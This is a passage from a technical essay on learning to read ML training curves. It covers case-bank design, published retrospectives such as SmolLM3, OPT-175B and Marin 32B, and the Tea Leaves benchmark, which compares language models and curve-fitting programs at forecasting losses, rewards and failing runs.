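The surviving runs are less varied than you would expect from their number. The 150 fine-tuning runs in the test set form only 60 independent groups, because many runs continue or branch from others. A single project supplied two-thirds of the runs, so the case bank should limit how many come from each project. It should also put related runs either all in practice or all in the test. Otherwise, a learner could recognize a test run from a related one they saw in practice.

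Sparse logs are another problem. For one run of 29,329 steps, the tracker returned a sample of 3,000 records, about one step in ten. A spike lasting a single step would probably be missing from that sample. The typical run from the wider community had only 308 logged points. Exercises on spikes need the full history, but a sparser one is enough for exercises on how a run ends.

Failures are scarce. Zhao and colleagues indexed 358 runs whose measurements showed a failure, such as a loss that jumped and never recovered, a collapsed reward or a number that overflowed. Of these, 171 failed late enough and had complete enough logs to test for early warnings. The labels describe what went wrong but not why, so people could use these runs to practice detecting and forecasting failures, but not classifying their causes. That would require failures that someone had investigated or deliberately produced.

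An exercise can also give away the answer by showing the curve that was used to label the failure. In a sample of 100 failures, the researchers had labeled 38 using the KL divergence, a measure of how far reinforcement learning has moved a model from its starting point. A learner who can see that curve may only have to notice that it crossed a threshold. The exercise should hide that curve or cut off the run well before it crosses the threshold.

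A plot's length can also give away the answer. If plots of failing runs stop just before the failure and plots of healthy runs continue to the end, learners will soon notice that short plots mean failure. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by matching each failing run with two healthy ones from the same source and showing all three over the same part of training. In another test, they stopped each run at up to four points and showed only what the program had logged by then. A person could practice the same way, estimating the probability of failure at each stop.

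Learners should see the run's settings as well as its curves. Waite and colleagues cite an analysis of 16 studies in which information about the patient helped doctors find more abnormalities without raising more false alarms. For a training run, the equivalent information includes the learning rate schedule, the batch size and any planned changes of data. Names that might identify the run should stay hidden.

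After each answer, the program would reveal the rest of the curve and score the prediction, for example by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of failure scores 0.09 if the run fails and 0.49 if it doesn't. A third of the runs in the matched set fail, so a learner who always answered one in three would average 0.22. A learner who averages worse than 0.22 has not yet gained anything from looking at the curves.

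The bank also needs a way to handle surprising errors. When a prostate scan and a biopsy disagree, Dias and colleagues want a review to determine whether the image was poor, the radiologist misread it or the scan could not have shown the answer. An experienced researcher could sort the training runs that learners miss most often in the same way. If the log was too sparse, the case should be removed. If nothing in the log could have revealed the failure, learners should be told, because otherwise they may invent a sign that isn't there.

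The matched set has two healthy runs for every failing one, a ratio chosen for research. Later practice sessions should come closer to the failure rate in the team's own runs, but learners should not know the rate in advance. In experiments that Waite and colleagues describe, readers who expected more abnormal X-rays looked at the images for longer and became less confident that normal ones were normal.

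Teams could avoid some of these problems, as well as questions of permission, by using their own logs, which include unpublished failures. Zhao and colleagues did not check the license of every public run, and they left out some reinforcement learning runs because they would have needed the owners' consent to redistribute them.

### A trial of the case bank

Before testing whether the case bank teaches anything, a team should check that it measures skill. Researchers who have monitored many runs should do better on it than people who understand machine learning but have rarely watched a run. If they don't, the cases may be too hard, or the experienced researchers may rely on information that the bank leaves out.

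The trial itself could randomly assign newcomers to three groups, each with 15 hours of study:

- The feedback group predicts how about 300 runs will end and sees each outcome immediately.
- The exposure group makes the same predictions about the same runs but never sees the outcomes.
- The reading group studies written explanations of the same kinds of failure, with worked examples.

Comparing the feedback and exposure groups would show whether seeing the outcomes matters, which we can't learn from the number of cases radiologists read. Comparing them with the reading group would show whether the case bank works better than ordinary teaching.

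Everyone would take a test before the study period, another right after it and a third three months later. Each test would have 24 failing runs and 48 healthy ones, all from projects that do not appear in the practice set. The 171 usable public failures would be just enough, with 99 for practice and 72 for the three tests. But keeping the projects separate would probably make some of these failures unusable, so the organizers would need to add some of their own.

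The main result would be the AUC, because raising more alarms doesn't by itself increase it. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² people, where σ is the standard deviation of scores within a group. If σ is 0.085, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 46 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 12. This value of σ is a guess and should be replaced with an estimate from a pilot study.

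If the feedback group does no better than the others, the logs may contain too little information to predict failure, however good the teaching is. None of the forecasters that Zhao and colleagues tested could reliably identify failing runs in advance. The tests should therefore include some questions that can be answered from the logs, such as whether a spike is already recovering or which of two runs with different learning rates will end with the lower loss. If the group improves only on these questions, that would suggest that people can learn to read curves but that the curves contain little advance evidence of failure.

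Doing well on the test would not prove that people had become better at their jobs. Waite and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists performed differently on mammograms in the laboratory than in the clinic. To check for this, participants could spend a few months after the trial recording a prediction for each real run they monitor, before its outcome is known. The organizers would also need to note which runs someone stopped early, because predictions about those runs could not be checked unless the team let a random few continue.

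## Case reports from the training of large models

The logbooks and retrospectives that some experienced teams publish are the best sources on how they read a run while it is still costing them money, whereas a case bank tests people on runs that have already finished. From the more detailed ones, a reader can work out what the team saw, what they compared it with, what they concluded and whether they were right.

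### SmolLM3: a normal loss curve and disappointing scores

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model. Two days into the run, after about 1 trillion tokens, the loss was falling, the benchmark scores were rising, and the logs showed no sign of a problem.

But the team was also comparing those scores with SmolLM2's. This earlier model has 1.7 billion weights and a similar recipe, and the team had kept checkpoints from throughout its training. SmolLM3 was bigger and had better data, so it should have scored higher after the same number of tokens, but it scored lower.

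The SmolLM3 team suspected the training software because they had already tested their changes to the architecture and the data. One of the few untested differences from SmolLM2 was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights across several processors. SmolLM2 had fit on one processor, but SmolLM3 needed two.

To check, they trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with SmolLM3's recipe twice, once split across two processors and once unsplit. The split version had a consistently higher loss and lower scores, because both processors used the same random seed to generate their share of the starting weights. This made the two shares correlated when they should have been independent. Once each processor had its own seed, the split and unsplit models matched. Further runs with three billion weights also ranked the old and new recipes as expected.

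The evidence for this diagnosis is stronger than in most public cases because the team reproduced the fault, removed it and saw the symptom disappear. They fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap and restarted from the beginning, discarding about 20,000 processor-hours, or 9% of the length of the full run. They judged that the faulty run would have produced a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

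The loss curve contained evidence of the bug, since the paired runs differed in loss, but the team had no curve from a correct version of SmolLM3 to compare it with. SmolLM2's curve was a poor substitute because the two models divide text into tokens differently, which makes their losses per token, unlike their benchmark scores, hard to compare.

The team's test runs before the launch hadn't exposed the bug either. Those models also had three billion weights and used the same split, so they all had the same faulty start. Comparisons among them still made sense but couldn't reveal a fault they all shared.

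### Noise that the team had seen before

An earlier problem in the same project looks more like recognition at a glance. Soon after the first launch, the team replaced the data loader (the program that feeds text to the model), and the new loss curve looked noisier than the old one. The noise reminded them of a bug from a few years before, when their code had shuffled documents but not the sequences inside a batch, which caused small spikes.

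They checked the new loader and found that it read each document's sequences in order, so a single long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch. They reshuffled the data in about an hour, and the loss was smooth after the relaunch.

The team decided where to look by remembering a single earlier case, whereas the officers in Klein's fireground study rarely recalled a particular fire. The team then settled the question by reading the code. They also had the smoother curve from the old loader for comparison. A newcomer who had seen only the noisy curve might have taken the noise for normal variation.

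The team had more trouble with training speed, which fell steeply within hours of the first launch. They suspected the hardware, and their monitoring showed that the fall coincided with slow disk reads. Moving the data to disks inside each machine fixed that, but sharp drops in speed continued. They kept suspecting the hardware until they saw the same drops on every machine they tried.

The remaining difference from their test runs was the planned number of steps. The old loader built an index that grew with every step, so they replaced it. Their first diagnosis had been correct, but a second fault caused much the same symptom.

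### OPT-175B: steering by hand

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, around the end of 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures in a cluster of 992 processors. The number of restarts therefore doesn't measure how often the loss diverged, which was a separate problem.

When the loss diverged, the loss scale and the overall size of the final layer's activations (the numbers that the layer outputs) tended to change as well. The model's weights were in FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds very small gradients to zero. To prevent this, the program multiplied the loss by a factor, the loss scale, before computing the gradients, then divided the gradients by the same factor. Such programs lower the loss scale whenever a gradient overflows and raise it after a stretch without overflows,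 so a loss scale that collapsed toward zero meant that gradients were overflowing repeatedly.

The engineers decided how far back to go by looking for a checkpoint where the loss scale was still at least 1.0 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing without limit. They restarted there with a lower learning rate, set by hand. They had planned for the learning rate to decline linearly, but the actual schedule included several of these manual changes.

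The run recovered after these decisions, and the team finished the model. It is less clear what caused the recovery, because the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate at the same time, and the paper reports no copy of the run that continued at the old rate. The engineers also tried a simpler optimizer, but progress stalled and they switched back. Resetting the loss scale rescued the run from some divergences but not others.

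*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) gives unofficial notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, one of the engineers. A team of five had three months, and the training alone needed about 33 days. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. They also found a bug in their code for tensor parallelism, which also caused trouble later for SmolLM3. They had no formal process for experiments and made most decisions by debate.

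*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, university course notes drawing on the team's 114-page logbook, reports that staff spent much of the day watching curves. They were also under pressure to act quickly because, according to the logbook, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

### How practice has changed

The loss scale, one of the signals that the OPT engineers relied on, has since become less common. According to Teague, the team overlooked bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers about the same range of magnitudes as 32-bit numbers. Programs that use bfloat16 generally don't need a loss scale, so an engineer who had learned to watch for its collapse would no longer have that signal.

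Teams have also turned some judgments into rules. Google's engineers saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, in the same period as OPT. *COPUS* describes how they went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the data that had set off the spike. This worked. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* notes that the team also replayed the same batches from other checkpoints and got no spikes. The spikes therefore required both a particular batch and a particular state of the weights.

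*K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier K2 model, describes how the engineers wrote down in advance when to intervene. They rolled back training only for wide spikes that met a threshold, because they had seen such spikes hurt the model's later performance on some tasks. When a severe spike appeared around step 464,000, they detected it immediately.

Experience with one generation of models can still mislead people about the next. The vast majority of K2-V2's spike episodes came in the first 40% of training. In six later runs that held the learning rate at its peak, *K2-Horizon* found that only 43 to 67% of spike episodes came that early. An engineer who had learned from K2-V2 that spikes are an early problem might have stopped watching for them too soon.

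Researchers can now study some instabilities without risking a large run. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reproduced two known types in small models by raising the learning rate. They also showed that the remedies used on large models worked on the small ones. One of these, QK-norm, keeps attention scores from growing out of control by rescaling the vectors that the attention layers compare.

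Some comparisons with reference runs are now automatic. *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a short test that the lab's engineers run whenever they merge outside updates into their own copy of a training library. The loss, gradient norm and peak memory use must match a baseline exactly. The test catches updates that break working code, but it would miss an error like SmolLM3's if the baseline already contained it.

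### Marin 32B: spikes that experts disagreed about

Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, began training a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. The run had many more loss spikes than the project's earlier 8-billion-parameter run or a 70-billion-parameter trial.

When a colleague of the Marin team posted the run's loss curve online, experienced people disagreed about it. The team wrote that some said the run was doomed, others hedged, and a few trusted people said privately that it was probably fine. The team itself considered a spike acceptable if the loss recovered quickly and its long-term course didn't change.

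They also found it reassuring that the new model was well ahead of the earlier one for the same amount of computation. But this was weak evidence that the spikes were harmless, because the two models had different training data and batch sizes, as they acknowledged, and a model that is ahead of its predecessor can still develop problems later in training.

The team noticed that the gradient norm was usually around 0.2 and that much higher values often came before a spike, so at step 56,400 they lowered the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2 as a precaution. They later limited the size of the weight updates too, because it jumped even earlier than the gradient norm did. These measures softened the spikes but didn't stop them. The team also accidentally turned off the update limit for several thousand steps, which may have made things worse.

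Around step 80,000, the loss rose very slightly. The rise would have been easy to dismiss when plotted on the same vertical scale as an earlier harmless spike, but the team took it seriously because the loss did not return to its previous level.

Rebuilding the optimizer's history from an earlier checkpoint steadied the run for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. Next the team tried a different optimizer, Muon. The loss looked lower at first, partly because some of Muon's settings were still warming up, but later it began to climb. Finally they added QK-norm and continued from the weights at step 80,000. The loss jumped, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and did not spike again.

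Both groups of commentators were partly right. The spikes came from a weakness that got worse, but the run wasn't doomed, since the team kept the weights from the first 80,000 steps. Nobody seems to have said when the run would fail or what failure would look like, so the predictions can't be scored fairly.

The team already knew that QK-norm was a good idea. Their original mistake was to think they could do without it because both reference runs, the smaller model and the 70-billion-weight trial, had been stable without it.

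A more careful way to judge a spike is to test for hidden damage. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on a model of biological sequences and structures, uses held-out data to compare checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike, and finds about the same validation loss. This is better evidence than a recovery in the training loss, but it applies only to the spikes tested. Marin's early spikes might have passed the same test while the underlying weakness remained.

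### When the data or the measurement changes

Near step 190,000, Marin's training loss moved to a new level and stayed there. The team would normally expect this after a change in the training data, but they hadn't made one. The validation loss stayed steady. They concluded that the model was fine and that the order of the data had caused the shift.

The researchers had already begun to suspect their shuffling method, which stepped through the data at a fixed interval and could produce long stretches of related text. They went back to step 160,000 and used a better shuffle, and the shift did not recur. They also changed some of the math data, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the shuffle, but the mismatch between two curves that should move together had correctly indicated a problem with the data.

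While training Mellum2, engineers saw the load-balancing loss move to a different level after they transferred the run to another computing cluster. Mellum2 is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, and this loss measures how evenly the router spreads the work. The model's behavior had not changed, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces the shift to the way the training library accumulates the measurement.

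The same run also had 16 downward spikes in each phase of training. The data came in 16 equal parts, each with duplicate documents at about the same position, and a model more easily predicts text it has just seen. The number and spacing of the spikes help identify the cause, because an instability in the optimizer would be unlikely to follow the layout of the files.

Marin reports that after the team lengthened the periods in which it lowered the learning rate for an earlier model, the model's loss improved on Wikipedia and ordinary web pages but got worse on text from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The loss got worse because some of the test texts ended with a space and the training texts did not, and the longer decay had made the model more confident that no space should follow. Someone looking only at the scores could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model was getting worse at informal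 English.

Later in the same project, the training loss began to creep up as the team lowered the learning rate further than before. Dismissing this slow drift would have been the opposite mistake. In the retrospective, the reaction is one word, "What?" The team reset the optimizer and removed weight decay, which helps keep weights small, but neither helped. They then repeated the run while logging the size of many parts of the model, and saw the weights of the output layer growing explosively. A small penalty on the model's raw scores fixed the problem. Although the team was experienced and the loss plot was clear, they couldn't identify the cause until they had measured something else.

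### Faults that only reading the outputs revealed

After SmolLM3's main training, Hugging Face fine-tuned early versions to hold conversations. The evaluation scores looked fine, but when team members asked the model to talk like a pirate, it didn't. A bug had deleted the custom system message, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation, from every training example. Data meant to teach the model to follow such instructions made up 64% of the examples.

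Fixing the bug did not change the evaluation scores, so nobody could have found it from the scores, however well they read them. The tests covered math, code, general knowledge and some kinds of instruction following, but not personas. Similarly, the team had trained an earlier SmolLM model on a dataset that looked excellent on paper, then found that the model answered "How are you?" with equations. Hugging Face now advises people to talk to their models even when the scores look good.

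A fault can be hard to notice in a single answer or conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No evaluation score collapsed and no training metric spiked. A single mention seemed harmless or even charming, and the habit became hard to miss only over several model generations.

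According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. These counts helped to locate the cause. OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward that accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. But someone first had to read the outputs to know what to count.

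Reading the raw text can also help explain a strange score. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model scored about 22 points lower than the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but did much better when the team formatted the questions differently. The team then found that the training data accidentally included test questions.

Such contamination usually raises a score, but here it lowered the score. The model had seen the questions in one format, and it assigned such low probability to the special tags in the other format that its answers got worse. After the team replaced the contaminated data with other math data, the score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. The weakest comparable model still scored higher, at 76.4%, so contamination was probably not the only problem.

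### What the public record leaves out

SmolLM3's noisy loss is the only one of these cases where the look of the loss curve clearly led people to the cause. In the others, they needed a reference run, a second measurement or the text itself. This may partly reflect which cases people write up, since an engineer who recognizes a familiar problem and fixes it in five minutes has little reason to publish a retrospective.

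The record is also small. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) recommends training logbooks as one of the best ways to learn about instabilities and lists six public ones. Most come from projects that ended with a working model, because teams have less incentive to document a run they abandoned. The logbooks include some false alarms, but only those that took effort to resolve. Readers can't tell from them how often experienced people worry about a healthy run or overlook a failing one.

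Published training curves can omit much of what the engineers saw. In the first phase of pre-training K2-Horizon's flagship model, 69% of spike episodes happened on branches that the team later discarded, as did 35% in the second phase. Those spikes are missing from the finished model's history, so someone who learned from the final curve alone would think the run was more stable than it was.

Short accounts leave out even more. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) dates the persistent loss spikes to around step 70,000. The longer retrospective shows that the team was worried enough to tighten the clipping almost 14,000 steps earlier.

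In *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a gallery of loss curves, the engineer Stas Bekman writes that people develop an intuition by studying many such curves. He warns that by "understanding" he mostly means recognizing a pattern and knowing a remedy, and that his explanations are, more often than not, educated guesses.

The biggest gap in these accounts is information about the people who read the curves. Most accounts use "we", so a reader can't tell whether the person who remembered the old shuffling bug was the most experienced member of the team or just the one who had fixed it last time. They also usually leave out how long anyone looked at the plot and which other explanations came up first.

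The OPT team kept a written logbook alongside its automatic records because, according to course notes based on it, curves alone don't show why someone changed a setting or stopped a run. A team could make such a log more useful for studying expertise by recording who raised each concern, which plots they had open, and what they expected to happen next.

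## Forecasting tests: how much of a run's fate its early record shows

Experienced people disagreed about the spikes in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, but nobody seems to have made a forecast precise enough to score. Researchers have since used programs to make such forecasts for hundreds of finished runs. The results matter for human skill because people can learn only patterns that exist. If a program forecasts well, the early record must contain a pattern, but a program's failure doesn't prove there is none, since a better forecaster might still find one.

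### The Tea Leaves benchmark

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues released their 682 public runs as Tea Leaves, a benchmark for forecasting how language models train. It has 150 runs each of pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 runs that community members had uploaded to Hugging Face.

For each run, the forecaster gets the first 20% of the planned training, usually as ten averages that each cover 2% of the run. It also gets the settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts of the code. It then predicts the curve at eight points, every 10% from 30% to 100% of the run. For each point it gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time.

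The researchers tested 11 general-purpose language models against programs that take only numbers as input. The best of these programs at continuing a curve was LC-PFN, a neural network trained on artificial learning curves to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning (*Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, 2023).

An error of 0.1 means something different for a loss than for a reward, so the benchmark compares each forecast with a baseline that repeats the last observed value. For each run, the researchers divide the forecast's average error by the baseline's. They combine these ratios across runs with a geometric mean, R, and report the skill score S = 1 − R. Perfect forecasts score 1, forecasts that only match the baseline score 0, and worse ones score below 0.

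One question concerned a tiny language model that trained for 1,058 steps. Its loss averaged 11.21 in the first window and 6.79 in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predicted a loss of 5.70 at the halfway point and 4.98 at the end, and the recorded values were 5.70 and 5.14. Its average error over all eight points was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for repeating 6.79 at every point. Skill is one minus the ratio of these errors, or 0.96 on this run. When Claude Opus 5 saw only the curve, its average error was 0.58 and its skill 0.53.

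A skill of 0.66 means that the forecaster's error is typically about a third of the error from assuming that nothing will change. Most forecasts were much less accurate than this. To combine skill across runs, take the geometric mean of the error ratios, R, and subtract it from 1. If the ratios on two runs are 0.25 and 1.5, R is √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.61 and the combined skill is 0.39.

### Losses and rewards

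| Runs | Best language model | LC-PFN |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curves (pre-training and fine-tuning) | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Community runs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On loss curves, the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.66, and LC-PFN may be due to chance. LC-PFN has no information about the experiment beyond the curve, so the shape of a smooth loss curve must contain most of what any of these forecasters could use. The language models were more accurate than LC-PFN where the shape was less informative. The two strongest had errors 35% and 71% larger than LC-PFN's on the quarter of runs it forecast best, but 24 to 47% smaller on the other runs.

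Those two models also needed less of the curve. A test on 100 runs measured skill relative to a forecast that repeats the value at 20% of training. The two models scored 0.51 to 0.54 from the first 10% of training and 0.61 to 0.62 from the first 20%, while LC-PFN scored only 0.18 from the first 10%. Without any curve, both language models did worse than that simple forecast, but GPT-5.6 Sol still put runs from the same source in roughly the right order, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.82. The settings seem to predict which run will do better more reliably than they predict its loss.

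Knowing more about a run sometimes made forecasts worse. On 50 fine-tuning runs that went through the same data several times, Claude Opus 5 scored a skill of 0.57 when it saw only the curve and 0.01 when it had the full information. Once it knew how many passes there would be, it typically predicted a drop in loss 2.7 times the actual one, and nearly all its explanations mentioned memorization or overfitting. These effects are real, but it overestimated their size. Someone who learned about overfitting from a textbook could make the same mistake, and would need to see real outcomes to correct it.

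Rewards are harder to forecast because they are noisy. In one of the benchmark's examples, the reward's fluctuations over the first fifth of the run were as large as its rise. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 on reward runs with the full information and 0.33 with the curve alone, so the context helped here.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15 on the same runs because it kept predicting improvement. In about half of its answers, the predicted path went outside the range the reward ever reached. But on 30 runs whose rewards kept climbing, it was the only model whose final forecasts were not clearly too low. A researcher who always expects the reward to rise could therefore look skilled while working on a project where it does.

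The community runs were hardest to forecast partly because their logs were sparse. Each 2% window contained about seven measurements, compared with 59 in the main loss-curve sets. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the main sets' logs to that density and added similar noise, even a smooth curve fitted with hindsight became almost as inaccurate as it was on the community runs.

### The part that is chance

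Some of the difference between two runs is chance. Among Zhao and colleagues' small models, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.006 between runs with identical settings, so two such runs differ by about 0.007 on average. A researcher who runs an old and a new setting once each, and credits the new one with lowering the loss by 0.005, may be mistaking chance for an effect. Practice would not help them predict differences that are due to chance.

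But this noise accounts for little of the forecasters' error. Claude Opus 5's average error on pre-training runs from the Marin project was 0.15, about 25 times the noise. The comparison is rough because the noise estimate comes from small models that trained for only 500 steps. Another test used 129 runs that began after the researchers had fixed the benchmark. The best forecaster scored 0.76 on them, while a smooth curve fitted to each run with hindsight scored 0.90. Forecasters may be able to learn to close part of this gap, but some of it may come from events that they cannot predict from the first fifth of a run.

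### Failing runs

The failure tests used the 100 failing runs and 200 matched healthy ones, a set that would also suit a case bank. Each forecaster saw a window covering 10% of the run and estimated the probability of failure. The researchers scored the estimates by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the radiology studies.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.73 when the window ended 2% of the planned run before the failure, meaning that they rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four. Guessing would score 0.5. When the window ended 10% before the failure, they scored 0.61 and 0.67. In a run planned to last 30 days, the two windows would give about 14 hours and three days of warning. Decision trees using simple statistics of the curves did about as well, so the language models' general knowledge gave them no clear advantage.

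A monitor must also decide when to raise an alarm. Zhao and colleagues set each monitor to give about one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The decision trees caught 41% of the failures, GPT-5.6 Sol 36%, a rule based on the gradient norm 30%, and a rule based on loss spikes 17%. A threshold on the KL divergence, which was also used to define many of the failures, caught 51%.

Stopping a run at every alarm would often waste more training than it saved. On average, acting on the decision trees' alarms would have saved 20% of the planned training for each failing run, but lost 17% for each healthy one. If an hour of healthy training lost matters as much as an hour saved on a failing run, this policy is worthwhile only when more than 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.20), or 46%, of runs fail. For most teams, such an alarm would be a reason to inspect the run more closely rather than stop it.

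Unusual settings on their own seem to be a poor reason to expect a run to fail. Of the 90 alarms the researchers examined, 77% of the false ones cited the run's settings, compared with 50% of the correct early ones, which more often cited the curve's shape and the gradient norm. GPT-5.6 Sol was barely better than chance when given only the settings or the first 10% of a run.

Signs of a coming failure may appear outside the usual plots. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, deliberately added rounding errors to the attention calculation of a model with eight billion weights. In one run, their measurement became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and the gradient norm were still falling.

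The test measures how the attention weights changed over a recent stretch of training. Ordinary random errors push the weights in many directions and partly cancel, so their total after n samples is proportional to √n. The rounding error is biased toward the same few directions, so its total is proportional to n. After 10,000 samples, the random part has grown 100-fold and the biased part 10,000-fold, which concentrates the change in those few directions. This is hard to see in the weights themselves because their random starting values are much larger than the recent changes.

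Huang and colleagues knew which fault to look for and designed the measurement around it, so their result doesn't show that a team would get 4,000 steps of warning of an unexpected problem. But it does mean that the forecasters' poor results on ordinary logs don't prove failures are unpredictable. An engineer might learn to predict some failures by adding the right plot, but not by practicing more with the existing ones.

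### Related runs, tools and training

GPT-5.6 Sol forecast loss curves more accurately when it was shown similar past runs. For each of 125 questions, Zhao and colleagues searched a database of 1,726 runs for the three with settings most similar to those of the run being forecast. They excluded runs from the same sweep, a set of runs that vary only a few settings such as the learning rate. Adding the three complete curves to the prompt cut the model's error by 39%. Adding one cut it by 25%, five did no better than three, and randomly chosen runs barely helped.

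The benefit seems to come more from the related runs than from any special ability to interpret them. A curve-fitting network given the same three curves and the settings reached a skill of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 11 to 16% of the questions, the related runs more than doubled the error. Still, this is the best quantitative support for comparing a run with earlier ones, which is how the SmolLM3 team noticed a fault in theirs.

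Letting language models work as agents helped much less. They had up to 20 turns and access to files and Python, and in one version they could also search papers and code. The agents fitted curves and read the code, but their skill rose by at most 0.11 and sometimes fell, while each answer cost 2 to 18 times as much. In an earlier pilot of 250 attempts, no agent changed a forecast after writing it down.

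Zhao and colleagues taught a small open model, with two billion weights, to read loss curves by fine-tuning it on logs from only 918 runs, which took a little over an hour on one processor. Its skill rose from 0.58 to 0.69 on pre-training runs and from 0.18 to 0.61 on fine-tuning runs, about level with Claude Opus 5. In a separate comparison, training on half of the runs worked about as well as using all of them, but a quarter was clearly too few.

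Half of the 918 training runs had a loose connection to a test run, such as a shared family name, which could have inflated these scores. But the small model also scored 0.72 on the 129 later runs, and it had not trained on any runs from the people who produced them. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.74.

With the same training, the small model did worse on rewards than a forecast that repeats the last value. A later version, trained for longer on 8,691 runs, reached a skill of 0.22 on a different set of reward curves. Models may be able to learn to forecast rewards too, but only with many more examples.

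### Deciding which runs to stop

Researchers often forecast a run's outcome to decide whether to give it more computing time. According to *Learning to Rank Learning Curves* (2020), human experts commonly compare a new run's curve with that of the best run so far and stop the new run if it seems unlikely to do better. Attempts to automate this decision date back to at least 1994, when a method cited in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) fitted power laws to learning curves to decide whether a network was worth training fully. A power law has the form a + b·x^(−c), where x is the amount of training so far and a is the level the curve approaches.

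Stopping a run because it is forecast to finish behind another differs from stopping it because it has finished learning. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) uses "early stopping" for the second case, in which the curve has flattened or begun to show overfitting. A program can check for a flat curve without forecasting, but it needs a forecast to tell whether a run that is still improving will end up behind another.

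Both kinds of rule can fail on an unfamiliar shape. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* reports a benchmark of three tasks on which early stopping did not work, probably because the curves had an inflection point. None of the artificial curves used to train LC-PFN had that shape. A person who had seen only curves that flatten steadily would probably stop the same runs too soon.

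Tea Leaves replays this decision on finished sweeps. If a team trains each of a sweep's n runs for 20% of its length and then continues only m of them, it uses 0.2 + 0.8m/n of the compute needed to train them all in full. For a team that continues one run out of ten, that is 28%.

In each of ten pre-training sweeps from two projects, Zhao and colleagues continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first. The gap between its final loss and the best run's averaged at most 1% of the sweep's range. Matching that result by continuing the runs that were leading at 20% of training required keeping a quarter of the runs in one project and half in the other. The forecasts therefore saved 34% of the compute in the first project and 43% in the second.

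But these are the favorable cases. The researchers also compared all the main language models with the simple rule of keeping the leaders, continuing a quarter of the runs in every sweep. The models did better than the rule in 26 comparisons, the same in 366 and worse in 141. The run that leads early in training often wins, so a forecaster has little room to improve on the rule.

Accurate forecasts also don't guarantee good choices. On the Marin sweeps, Claude Opus 5 had a higher skill score than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the runs it ranked first finished much further from the best. Overestimating every loss in a sweep by the same amount lowers a forecaster's skill score but leaves its ranking correct, whereas small errors that differ from run to run can change which run it ranks first. A test of human readers should therefore have them predict both a run's final loss and which of two runs will end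 lower.

Language models were most useful when someone told them about a change that the curve did not yet show. In each of 36 pairs of runs from the researchers' own sweep, part of one run's weights was frozen after the visible portion of the curve. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both picked the better run every time, while choosing the current leader was right 46% of the time. Always picking the unchanged run would have scored just as well, so the researchers ran a second sweep in which some of the changes helped. The models then got 36 and 35 of 36 pairs right. The effects in these tests were large and of a single kind. On a subtler change, to how long the learning rate decays, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than guessing.

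Explaining a curve afterward is easier than forecasting it. When the strongest models saw two finished curves and two sets of settings, they matched each curve to its settings correctly 82 to 86% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also forecast each curve from its first 20% under each set of settings. Choosing the settings whose forecast was closer to the actual curve was no more accurate than chance. Similarly, a researcher who can explain a finished run convincingly may have had little idea how it would end.

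### People predicting the results of experiments

No one seems to have published a measurement of how well people forecast training runs from their curves. The closest user study may be *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (2025), in which 14 people tried to improve models during training. They worked with a picture of how each model grouped its data, and the study did not ask them to predict a curve.

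Researchers have, however, tested whether experts can predict which research idea will perform better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, recruited 25 specialists in natural language processing. The experts read descriptions of two methods and predicted which would do better on most of a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs and spent about nine minutes per pair. Most had published on the topic.

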